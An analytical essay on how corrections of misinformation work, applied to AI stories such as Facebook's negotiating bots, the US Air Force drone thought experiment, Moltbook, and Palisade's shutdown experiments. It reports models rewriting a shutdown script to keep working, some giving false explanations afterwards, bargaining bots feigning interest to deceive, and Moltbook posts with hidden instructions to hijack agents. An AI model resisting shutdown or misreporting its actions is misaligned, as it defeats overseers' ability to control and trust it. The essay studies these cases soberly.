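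Only some corrections of misalignment claims offer another explanation for the model's behavior. A statement that a story was "misleading" leaves readers wondering why the model did what it did. The reanalysis of the shutdown experiments proposed ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, as the cause. Having this alternative explanation should make the correction easier for readers to accept, whether or not it is right.

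Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work better when they are coherent, when they fit the audience's worldview and when they come from the source of the original error. They work less well after a delay, after the claim has been repeated many times, or when people heard the claim from a credible source. Many misalignment claims come from the company that built the model, and readers have reason to find that company credible on the subject.

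*Fact-Checking* found weaker effects when the correction refuted only part of a claim. This is a problem for disputes about AI, where an honest correction often has to admit that the behaviour occurred and dispute only the reason for it. The label may matter too. According to *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a correction of a scientific claim is more effective when presented as a "fact-check" than as a scientific disagreement, and people believe it more when its source seems expert and honest. Calling an unresolved dispute a fact-check could therefore make a correction more persuasive, but it would be inaccurate.

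The format of a correction seems to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared formats in four experiments and found little difference as long as the main elements were present. Format may have more influence on how long a correction lasts. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), beliefs stayed corrected longest when the correction showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were better at recognising later that they had seen a correction.

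### Retracted studies and failed replications

Few experiments have tested what people believe about a study after learning that a journal has retracted it. *The Undead Findings are Among Us* (Zwaan, 2014) describes one by the psychologist Tobias Greitemeyer. Two groups of psychology students read a summary of a real study that had linked height to kindness. It reported that people who rode up an escalator became more helpful than people who rode down. A control group read nothing about the study. All three groups rated how likely such a link was, then wrote down any ideas they had about it.

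Greitemeyer then told one of the two groups that the data were fabricated, that the journal had retracted the paper and that no scientific evidence supported the link. When everyone rated the link again, this group believed in it less than the students who had not heard about the retraction, but more than the control group. Students who had thought of more explanations for the link kept more of their belief.

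The evidence for the leftover belief is thin. The experiment had 155 participants, and the difference between the students who knew of the retraction and the control group only just reached significance (p = 0.045). A reader who reanalysed the data in the comments under Zwaan's post got a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit equally well with some leftover belief and with none. Asking students to write down explanations before they heard of the retraction may also have strengthened the effect.

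Still, other experiments support the general pattern. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* lists several in which people still partly believed a study about firefighters' attitudes to risk after learning that it was invented. Greitemeyer also pointed out that the escalator finding was implausible, and that a retraction might do less to reduce belief in a plausible one. After decades of films about rebellious machines, many people probably find it plausible that a model would resist being switched off.

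Misalignment claims are more often challenged by a critical study than retracted. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, tested how people respond to such studies. In the first of three experiments, 96 Americans imagined telling their friends about a remarkable finding from a prestigious journal, then coming across a report by unknown researchers that the finding did not hold. Eriksson and Simpson varied whether the report appeared in the same journal or a low-ranked online one, and whether the original authors acknowledged it or stayed silent.

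Belief fell sharply when the same journal published the failed replication and when the original authors conceded. Each participant judged all four versions, so the contrast between them was obvious, which may have exaggerated the differences. But the result agrees with Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about corrections from the original source. A critique of a company's report that appears on someone else's blog, with no response from the company, has neither advantage.

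### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

Sometimes an article is accurate and only its headline misleads, so the text has no error to correct. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that emphasised a secondary detail instead of the main point. In one case the detail was the opposite of the main trend, and the headline was about a fall in burglaries.

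When a factual article had a misleading headline, people remembered the details that matched the headline better than those that contradicted it, according to a New Yorker report quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). They still drew sound inferences, apparently because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and adjust. With opinion articles, the misleading headline distorted their inferences as well.

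This matters for AI stories in which the article explains that researchers staged the situation but the headline does not. A caveat in the eighth paragraph can help readers who reach it, but the experiment suggests that they may remember it less well than the headline. The experiment did not cover people who see only the headline, since its participants were given the whole article.

### Little sign of a general backfire effect

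A correction backfires if people believe the claim more strongly after reading the correction. The average correction effect is positive in the meta-analyses by Chan and Albarracín and in *Fact-Checking*, whereas it would be negative if backfiring were the usual result. In 2014, Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* treated backfiring as an established fact, telling readers that attempts to correct inaccurate beliefs "can actually backfire".

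One version of the theory is based on familiarity. A correction has to repeat the false claim, which makes the claim more familiar, and familiar statements feel true. But in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with fictional news events, explicitly reminding people of the original claim significantly reduced its influence and helped them remember the retraction. If familiarity were a serious problem, the reminder would have made the correction less effective. Corrections that pair the false headline with the true one also work, which counts against the familiarity theory too.

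A minority may react the other way without this showing in the average, and prior beliefs weaken corrections, particularly in politics. But a correction that works less well has not backfired, so fear of backfire is a poor reason to leave a claim uncorrected or to avoid naming it. Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments give a better reason for caution, which applies only when most of those who see the correction have never heard the claim.

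### The cost in trust

News organisations have a reason to avoid corrections even when they work. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2024) showed people simulated Twitter feeds containing a news organisation's story about ISIS and randomly assigned them to see the organisation's own retraction, a third party's tweet questioning the story, both or neither. The survey had 2,862 respondents, according to a summary by News Co/Lab, a group that worked on it (*The Corrections Dilemma*, 2023).

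The organisation's retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than the third party's doubts did. It also reduced their trust in the organisation, though this loss was small compared with the gain in accuracy. Because the public benefits while the organisation loses trust, the organisation has an incentive to leave corrections to third parties, even though they are less effective.

Journalists may lose trust even when they correct someone else's error. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* reports a study in which participants put less trust in journalists who corrected claims the participants had initially found plausible. The researchers suggest that more detail and less combative language might help, but they have not tested this yet.

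Lower trust is not always a bad outcome, since someone who learns that an outlet published a false story has good reason to trust it a little less. But this is unfair to outlets that admit their errors, because readers of outlets that make the same errors and never admit them have no such reason to lower their trust.

### Reach multiplied by persuasion

A correction's effect on belief among everyone who saw the claim depends on how many of them it reaches and how many of those it persuades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a claim's readers believe it, and that a correction reaches 5% of the readers and persuades 60% of the believers it reaches. It then changes the minds of 3% of all believers (60% of 5%), so the share of readers who believe the claim falls from 50% to 48.5%. If the same correction reaches half of the readers, the share falls to 35%.

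As a formula:

belief afterwards = belief before × (1 − reach × persuasion)

Reach here means the share of the claim's readers who see the correction, and persuasion means the share of belief it removes among them. Starting from 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the claim's readers reached | Correction removes 20% of belief | Removes 60% | Removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
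| 10% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 50% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% | 41% | 23% | 5% |

Doubling reach has the same effect as doubling persuasion, because the formula multiplies them, but the two don't have the same room to grow. A correction that already removes 60% of belief can't become twice as persuasive, but one that reaches 5% of readers could in principle reach twenty times as many. If belief starts at 50%, a perfect correction that reaches 5% of readers lowers it to 47.5%, while one that removes 60% of belief and reaches 10% of readers lowers it to 47%.

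Wording matters more when reach is already high. Suppose a newsletter sends a correction to all its subscribers, 90% of them read it, and it removes only 20% of readers' belief in the claim. Reaching the remaining 10% would lower overall belief from 41% to 40%, while doubling the correction's persuasiveness would lower it to 32%. The low attention ratios measured for retractions and contradicting studies suggest that most corrections are limited more by reach than by wording. Publishing a correction where the claim appeared should increase its reach and, if Eriksson and Simpson are right, make readers more likely to accept it.

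The formula assumes that people who see the correction are as likely to believe the claim as everyone else, but they may not be. If only a fifth of the 5% who see it believed the claim, the same correction lowers overall belief from 50% to 49.4%. People who follow AI researchers closely may well see more corrections than most and be less likely to have believed the claims.

Laboratory experiments can estimate how much a correction changes people's beliefs but not how many people would see it, because the researchers decide who sees it. In their first online experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers kept every message on the screen for at least ten seconds. Freitag and colleagues placed the retraction in a short feed that respondents had agreed to read. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past a correction. Those who choose to read one may be unusually willing to change their minds, or may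 have doubted the claim all along, so the experimental estimates of belief change may not apply to them.

News readers may also need to remember a correction for months, whereas Johnson and Seifert's whole session took about 50 minutes. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* links forgetting a correction to believing the false claim again. Participants in the warehouse-fire experiments read the claim only once, but someone who follows AI news may see a famous claim many times before seeing any correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that repetition makes corrections less effective.

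## AI stories whose central event did not happen as told

Corrections are sometimes prompt and widely noticed. In 2017 and again in 2023, a false story about an AI system was publicly corrected within about two days of starting to spread widely, and many outlets covered the correction. A story about a social network for AI agents in early 2026 also drew corrections within a week, though it had no single author who could retract it. Nobody appears to have measured the reach of these stories and their corrections in the same units, so no attention ratio is available for any of them.

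### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

The chatbots came from an experiment on bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), of Facebook and Georgia Tech, collected 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of people who had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth different numbers of points to each person, and neither could see the other's values. The researchers trained a model to imitate these conversations, then improved it with reinforcement learning by having it negotiate with another model and rewarding it according to the value of the items it won.

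That reward did not depend on writing good English. When both models kept learning from their conversations, they drifted into strings of repeated words. The strings may have meant something. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." Lewis and colleagues mention the drift only in passing. To prevent it, they let only one of the two models learn and regularly retrained it on human dialogue.

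Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, dates the first news story about the language to 14 July, when the design site Co.Design ran an article on whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. The article quoted two of the researchers and reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. Lewis explained that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

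The panic began two weeks later, on 29 July, when the website Inquisitr took the strange dialogue from Co.Design and likened it to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Tech Times followed on 30 July, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets relied on IANS. IANS also wrongly placed the supposed shutdown just after a public quarrel about AI between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which made the story more dramatic. The Co.Design article that supplied the dialogue had included an accurate explanation two weeks before the false version took off.

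Gizmodo's *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017), published on 31 July, cites a headline claiming that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" the same day and said that changing the parameters of an experiment is different from unplugging AI. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) and a BBC correction followed on 1 August. The Drum reported on the BBC's correction in *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), and the Ghanaian radio station Citi 97.3 FM republished the BBC article as *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017).

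These corrections had small errors. McKay described the project as a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique, and The Register attributed the drift to a software bug, though the models were doing what their reward encouraged. The phrase "shut down" had some basis. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did mean turning them off briefly. A Facebook spokesperson said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the researchers had stopped the private language because it "wasn't what they set out to investigate". The stories were wrong about the motive, because nobody at Facebook had acted out of fear.

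Several outlets kept their headlines, including IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking*, The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* and Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*. In October, the Saudi university KAUST (2017) wrote that Facebook had decided to "switch them off as humans cannot understand the two machines", and then quoted the researchers' complaint about clickbait. Whoever wrote that page had seen the correction but still repeated the false motive, an apparent case of the continued influence effect.

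The paper also reported something closer to misalignment. The models sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the models had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Bluffing is normal in bargaining, so this is modest evidence of misalignment, but it is better evidence than the private language. The finding does not appear in any of the headlines collected by McKay, Sneha, The Register or The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017).

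### The drone that attacked its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a summit in London on air combat. It had just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, according to the Society's write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations.

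Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because refused strikes kept it from earning points. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The write-up quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", so readers had little reason to doubt that the simulation had been run.

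The passage was far down the page and seems to have drawn little notice for about a week. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog late on 1 June (Willison, 2023). By the next day, the aviation blog Fear of Landing could list five headlines about the drone (*Be Nice to Your Drone*, 2023). All five mentioned a simulation, so none reported a real death. The only figure for the story's reach comes from Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), which found one tweet with hundreds of shares.

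On 2 June, the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the Air Force had run any such simulation and suggested that Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context".

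Hamilton's explanation is more convincing than Stefanek's because the quoted remarks describe the training in detail and in the first person, and no missing context would make them hypothetical. The denial was also not conclusive, because a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base, as the military news site The War Zone pointed out. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run, and concluded only that no evidence remained for the story as first told. That conclusion is reasonable, since the story's only source has withdrawn the claim.

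Outlets amended their stories in different ways. The War Zone changed its headline, which now begins *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* and ends by calling the event a thought experiment. It also put the correction near the top, but further down it left in an older question about which fail-safes were in place "during the test". Willison inserted a marked update directly under the quotation. Gizmodo's Australian edition added the Society's clarification after the quotes.

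A post on the political site Daily Kos has the Society's full notice at the top but is still titled *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023). The trade site Defence Connect still has the headline *Skynet goes rogue*, followed by a flat statement that an AI drone attacked its operator. People who find these stories in search results or on social media may see just the headline, and of these outlets only The War Zone corrected its headline. On 2 June, Fear of Landing observed that many of the articles people were sharing still implied the event had happened.

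Later that year, Stratton and Kehrt began an investigative article for The War Horse, a military news site, with the drone story. They included both the denial and Hamilton's remark that the outcome was plausible. Their version is accurate and shows that a corrected story can still be a useful illustration.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum modelled on Reddit that is supposed to admit only AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software for building personal assistants that can use their owner's files and messaging apps. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans, the end of humanity and a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces where humans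 could not watch.

The investor Tunguz reported in a blog post, *Dissecting the Internet's Most Novel Creature*, that daily posts rose from 42 to 36,905 in 72 hours while a million humans watched. The million presumably excludes the many people who saw only screenshots elsewhere.

Doubts about the screenshots surfaced within a week. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three viral screenshots about private communication. Kahn reported in Fortune on 3 February that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. The security company Wiz found that anyone with modest technical skill could post as any agent. According to Quartz (2026), a Wired reporter got onto the site by posing as an agent, with ChatGPT's help.

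Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. That ratio may not reflect ordinary users. The Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a Wiz researcher had his own agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the other owners had about 30 agents each.

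*The Moltbook Illusion*, by Li (2026), is the most detailed attempt to separate people from agents, and it uses the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting on its own should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it should make those intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

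Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and found none that was clearly autonomous. The talk of consciousness, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The platform's instructions had suggested the phrase "my human", and the evidence on secret languages was mixed. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range, but Li attributed the theme to people because it became about one-seventh as common after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

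That last inference is weak. Posts with the phrase "my human" also became about four times rarer, and Li does not attribute those to people prompting their agents. Li's method also depends heavily on the shutdown, because neither the content of posts nor owners' account details showed any link with timing. Yet Li explains the restart in two incompatible ways, saying in one place that regular agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again, and in another that they needed no such help and returned before the humans did. The study makes it likely that people started much of the famous material, but it can't show who wrote a particular post.

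Some corrections went further than the evidence. MIT Technology Review reported that the post Karpathy had shared was by a human pretending to be a bot. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) generalized this to say that humans had written the platform's most dramatic posts. In March, the security writer Bruce Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) quoted a more careful passage from MIT Technology Review, which described even the bots' own posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". But the passage also quoted an expert who said that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction", which is too strong if an owner can set up an agent and leave it to post on a schedule.

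*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners leave the agent much more freedom than others. A hostile post may therefore come from an owner who asked for hostility, which would be misuse, or from a model filling in a loosely described character.

Much about Moltbook was real. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and gradually drifted from their stated personalities. Hostile early posts in a thread made later replies more hostile, though the agents seldom escalated a quarrel. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than four million posts and found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human communities. These findings don't depend on every agent having acted alone.

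The security problems were real too. Kahn reported that Wiz had found an unsecured database with 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys that let software act as an agent. Another analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Kahn argued that because these agents could act on their owners' computers, it might not matter much whether they were plotting or only imitating a plot.

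The plotting story continued to appear after these corrections. On 6 February, three days after publishing Kahn's article, Fortune ran Huamani's article under a headline in which the agents "plot to overthrow humans", though the text reported that people were posing as bots and that experts considered the panic premature. On 12 February, the description of a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026), still referred to bots that "plot our destruction", though it also mentioned sceptics. Five days later, the Boston public radio station WBUR put the correction in the headline of *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t* (2026).

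Moltbook also revived the Facebook story. Batra told Kahn that it felt like "that same movie" playing again, with people seeing intentions in things that had mechanical explanations. The Facebook models developed their shorthand because it helped them earn a reward, but the models on Moltbook were no longer in training and could not have learned a code that way. Kahn thinks they were imitating science fiction and human forum posts. Batra added that their training data probably included coverage of his own experiment. If so, the 2017 headlines helped produce the posts that led to the 2026 headlines, but nobody has tested this.

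### The false event and the general worry

The Facebook and drone stories were easy to correct quickly because in each case someone who knew what had happened was willing to say so. Batra had worked on the Facebook experiment, and Hamilton had given the talk about the drone. Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners, most of them unknown, so outsiders had to infer what had happened from security flaws, marketing accounts and the timing of posts. All three corrections arrived while people were still talking about the story, unlike most journal retractions.

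Quick corrections did not fix the pages that were already online, and those pages will leave some readers believing that the false events happened. The general worry behind each story may still have other support.

| Story | What did not happen | The general worry | Other evidence for the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook chatbots | Engineers shut the bots down in fear | AI agents may communicate in ways people can't follow | The drift itself was real, and OpenAI researchers saw agents invent a language in 2017 |
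| Air Force drone | A simulated drone killed its operator | An AI system that maximises a score may treat human control as an obstacle | OpenAI's boat-racing agent exploited its score, but had no supervisor to attack |
| Moltbook | Agents spontaneously conspired against humans | Agents that influence one another may cause harm | Hidden instructions and hostile replies affected real agents |

Anyone who still believes that Facebook's engineers panicked has missed the correction or not absorbed it. But the researchers did confirm that the agents' language drifted from English, so a person who still worries about AI agents using private codes may have read the correction carefully. Survey researchers could not distinguish between these two people by asking only how much they fear AI.

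The drone story needs more care because Hamilton withdrew the event but repeated the worry. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* placed his correction in the middle of the article, then argued that OpenAI had already seen AI agents "acting the same way" in 2016. In that experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing the course, scoring 20% more than human players. The experiment shows that a system can exploit a badly chosen score, but not that it can remove the person who supervises it, which was the alarming part of the drone story.

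Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Business Today quoted Gaurav Sen, who runs the company InterviewReady, treating the fake Moltbook posts as a reason to stop worrying that AI will take over in a few years. Fake posts on one website are hardly evidence either way. Stewart, who had exposed some of the fakes, told the Associated Press that AI agents acting on their own were "not science fiction" and that companies were quickly progressing towards more powerful ones.

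## The shutdown experiments and their reanalysis

On 24 May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, announced on X that some of OpenAI's models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This did happen, unlike the drone attack in Colonel Hamilton's talk, and other researchers have since reproduced it. The dispute is about why the models did it. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the main challenge by offering a rival explanation, but nobody has retracted any claims.

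### Palisade's test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave a fuller account on 5 July. The model works at a computer's command line, where it runs a command to fetch a simple maths problem, solves it and runs the command again for the next one. Partway through, a notice warns that the machine is about to shut down. If the model carries on as normal, a script stops the machine before the model finishes the set. But the model can edit files on the machine, including that script, so it can disable the shutdown and finish the set.

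With no instruction about shutdowns, o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI, still sabotaged the script in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with the instruction, while Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 3 let the shutdown go ahead in every run, even when they had not been told to.

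Critics of the May announcement objected that these instructions conflict, since a model can't finish its problems if it allows the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues therefore tried four clearer wordings, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The strictest added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. Codex-mini, a coding model, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it with the task unfinished.

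Two other variations had results that Schlatter and colleagues could not explain. Moving the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's made the models disable the script more often, even though OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. Setting the models to reason for longer had little effect on most of them, but it more than doubled sabotage by o4-mini.

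Schlatter and colleagues also looked for signs of a survival drive. Asking models to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down reduced resistance in o3 but not in the others. Warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", substantially increased resistance in every model they tested. They were cautious about this result because the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably identified it as fiction. They treated a survival drive as one hypothesis among several and wrote that the current generation of models posed "no significant threat".

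When Palisade asked the models to explain their actions, many acknowledged the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Others gave false accounts. One model claimed it had followed instructions to override the shutdown. Such explanations are weak evidence. OpenAI also does not show users its models' chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts.

### Reading Gemini's reasoning

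Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did not have this problem because it studied the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It built a version of the test from Palisade's published transcripts and examined what the model wrote just after the shutdown notice appeared.

Whenever Gemini was instructed to allow the shutdown but did not proceed straight to it, its reasoning mentioned a need to complete the task or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without that instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number with it. Gemini itself classified the runs, and people checked a sample.

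The researchers then changed the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed too. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Runs in which Gemini went straight on to the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdowns | 7% |
| It should allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
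| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

These figures can't be compared directly with Palisade's, which count only successful sabotage. DeepMind's researchers counted a run as a failure unless Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so it failed even if it only looked at a file and then accepted the shutdown. This probably explains why Gemini failed 16% of the time in their test but complied in every Palisade run with a similar instruction.

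DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The last row of the table matters because a model that valued its own survival would have reason to resist after the task too. To check that the clarified instructions did not work only on Gemini, the researchers gave them to o3 and o4-mini, and both complied in all 500 runs.

This evidence has some gaps. The rewritten prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems after the notice, because it had sometimes stopped and done nothing, apparently to accept the shutdown. The strict scoring counted this inaction as a failure, so part of the improvement from 84% to 100% may come from explaining how to comply rather than from clarifying which instruction had priority. The 1,000 successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The reanalysis did not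 include codex-mini, which had the highest rate that Schlatter and colleagues reported under clearer instructions.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that resistance might return in a modified version of the test. They still considered the original finding a legitimate concern, but they saw it as a risk of accidents rather than as misalignment, by which they meant a model pursuing its own agenda. Under Musheno's broader definition, a model that breaks one instruction to satisfy another is misaligned whatever its reason.

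### Who published first

Later accounts often get the order of events wrong. A post on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, says Palisade reported its finding in September 2025 and DeepMind responded shortly afterwards. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* says Palisade tightened its instructions in response to critics of a paper dated 13 September, but the strict wording the article quotes was already in Palisade's post of 5 July.

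According to a note in the DeepMind post, Palisade's follow-up came out while the post was being prepared, and a forum comment linked to the post on 25 August. The reanalysis therefore appeared after Palisade's July post and before its September paper. Both groups had been testing clearer instructions at about the same time, and much of what now reads as Palisade's reply to DeepMind was public before DeepMind's post.

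### Palisade's reply

Palisade's researchers agree with DeepMind's that the models resisted mainly to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. In an October update quoted by Live Science, they wrote that the most likely explanation was that during training "some models learn to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions". The two groups still disagree about whether the instructions were clear. If the model overrode clear instructions, the fault lies in the model, but if they were unclear, much of it lies with the people who wrote them.

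Several of Palisade's results are hard to explain by ambiguous instructions. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, according to Live Science. That small rise may not mean anything, but it is hard to see what was still ambiguous about an instruction that took priority over every other. Palisade also reported that some models still resisted when it used DeepMind's own phrase, which gave the shutdown instruction precedence over all others.

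The result with the developer's message also counts against a simple version of the ambiguity explanation. If it was unclear which of two instructions to follow, the model could have used the ranking it was trained on, which favoured the shutdown. An instruction placed further from the task may have less influence, but nobody has shown this.

Palisade's third point is that making the problems harder barely changed the rate of resistance. Gemini's reasoning had included remarks on how simple the problems were, and such simplicity might lead a model to treat the shutdown notice as the real puzzle. If so, harder problems should have reduced resistance. The result weakens one explanation of why the models might have misread the situation, but it does not show that they read it correctly.

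On the first point, DeepMind's researchers replied that Palisade's clearer prompts had worked less well than DeepMind's own in DeepMind's version of the test. They took this as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording. Palisade's researchers responded that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that removes a particular behaviour. They added that they had come across the resistance on about their second attempt, without searching long for a prompt that would produce it.

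Both arguments have some force. A prompt that removes the behaviour does not show that the original prompt was unreasonable, and a person told to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task" would probably not rewrite the shutdown script. But DeepMind's researchers based their change to the instructions on a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour, which they formed by reading Gemini's reasoning.

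### Other tests

The first comment under Palisade's July post describes a test of a related idea. Reasoning models are trained partly on problems whose answers a program can check, and the commenter suspected that the models behave as if a program were still scoring them. The commenter rewrote the prompt to say that once the shutdown notice appeared, the model would earn points for shutting down and none for the maths. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs, and codex-mini avoided it once. The o3 result is the most informative because the commenter had adjusted the prompt by trial and error on the other two models.

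The commenter then added a warning, much like Palisade's, that the model would never run again. The models still resisted in zero to two runs out of 100. DeepMind's threat to wipe Gemini had no effect either, so a threat to the model's existence seems to matter little once the instructions make shutdown the goal. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but it fits Palisade's explanation well, because a model trained to put its task first should shut down when that is the task.

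The write-up on BlueDot's blog reports a small replication from a one-week project in December 2025. Its author ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%), compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The replication confirms both groups' results for one model, but it can't show which prompt change mattered because the author changed several at once.

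Palisade Research has since moved the test to a robot. As in the original experiments, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it, according to a February 2026 notice on its news page.

### What would count as self-preservation

Part of the dispute is over what the experiment was meant to show. Researchers have long worried that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems fits this pattern even if it has no separate wish to survive. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that this was the interesting part of the result, and that writing an instruction against each unwanted strategy would not work for long.

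One of the DeepMind researchers replied that resistance tied to the task at hand is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and no longer considered the experiment evidence of such a tendency. That seems the right reading of the data, but how worried to be depends on whether developers can anticipate the conflicts their agents will face. DeepMind acknowledges in its post that they may not, since a user can hardly specify what a model should do in every situation.

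Later work has stated DeepMind's conclusion more firmly than DeepMind did. In 2025 DeepMind's researchers wrote that their results did not rule out self-preservation and were compatible with a mild preference for it. In March 2026, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, called the behaviour "an artifact of unclear instructions, not self-preservation". Two of the DeepMind researchers had advised Gerson and Aditya, but the paper reported no new shutdown experiments that would justify the stronger wording.

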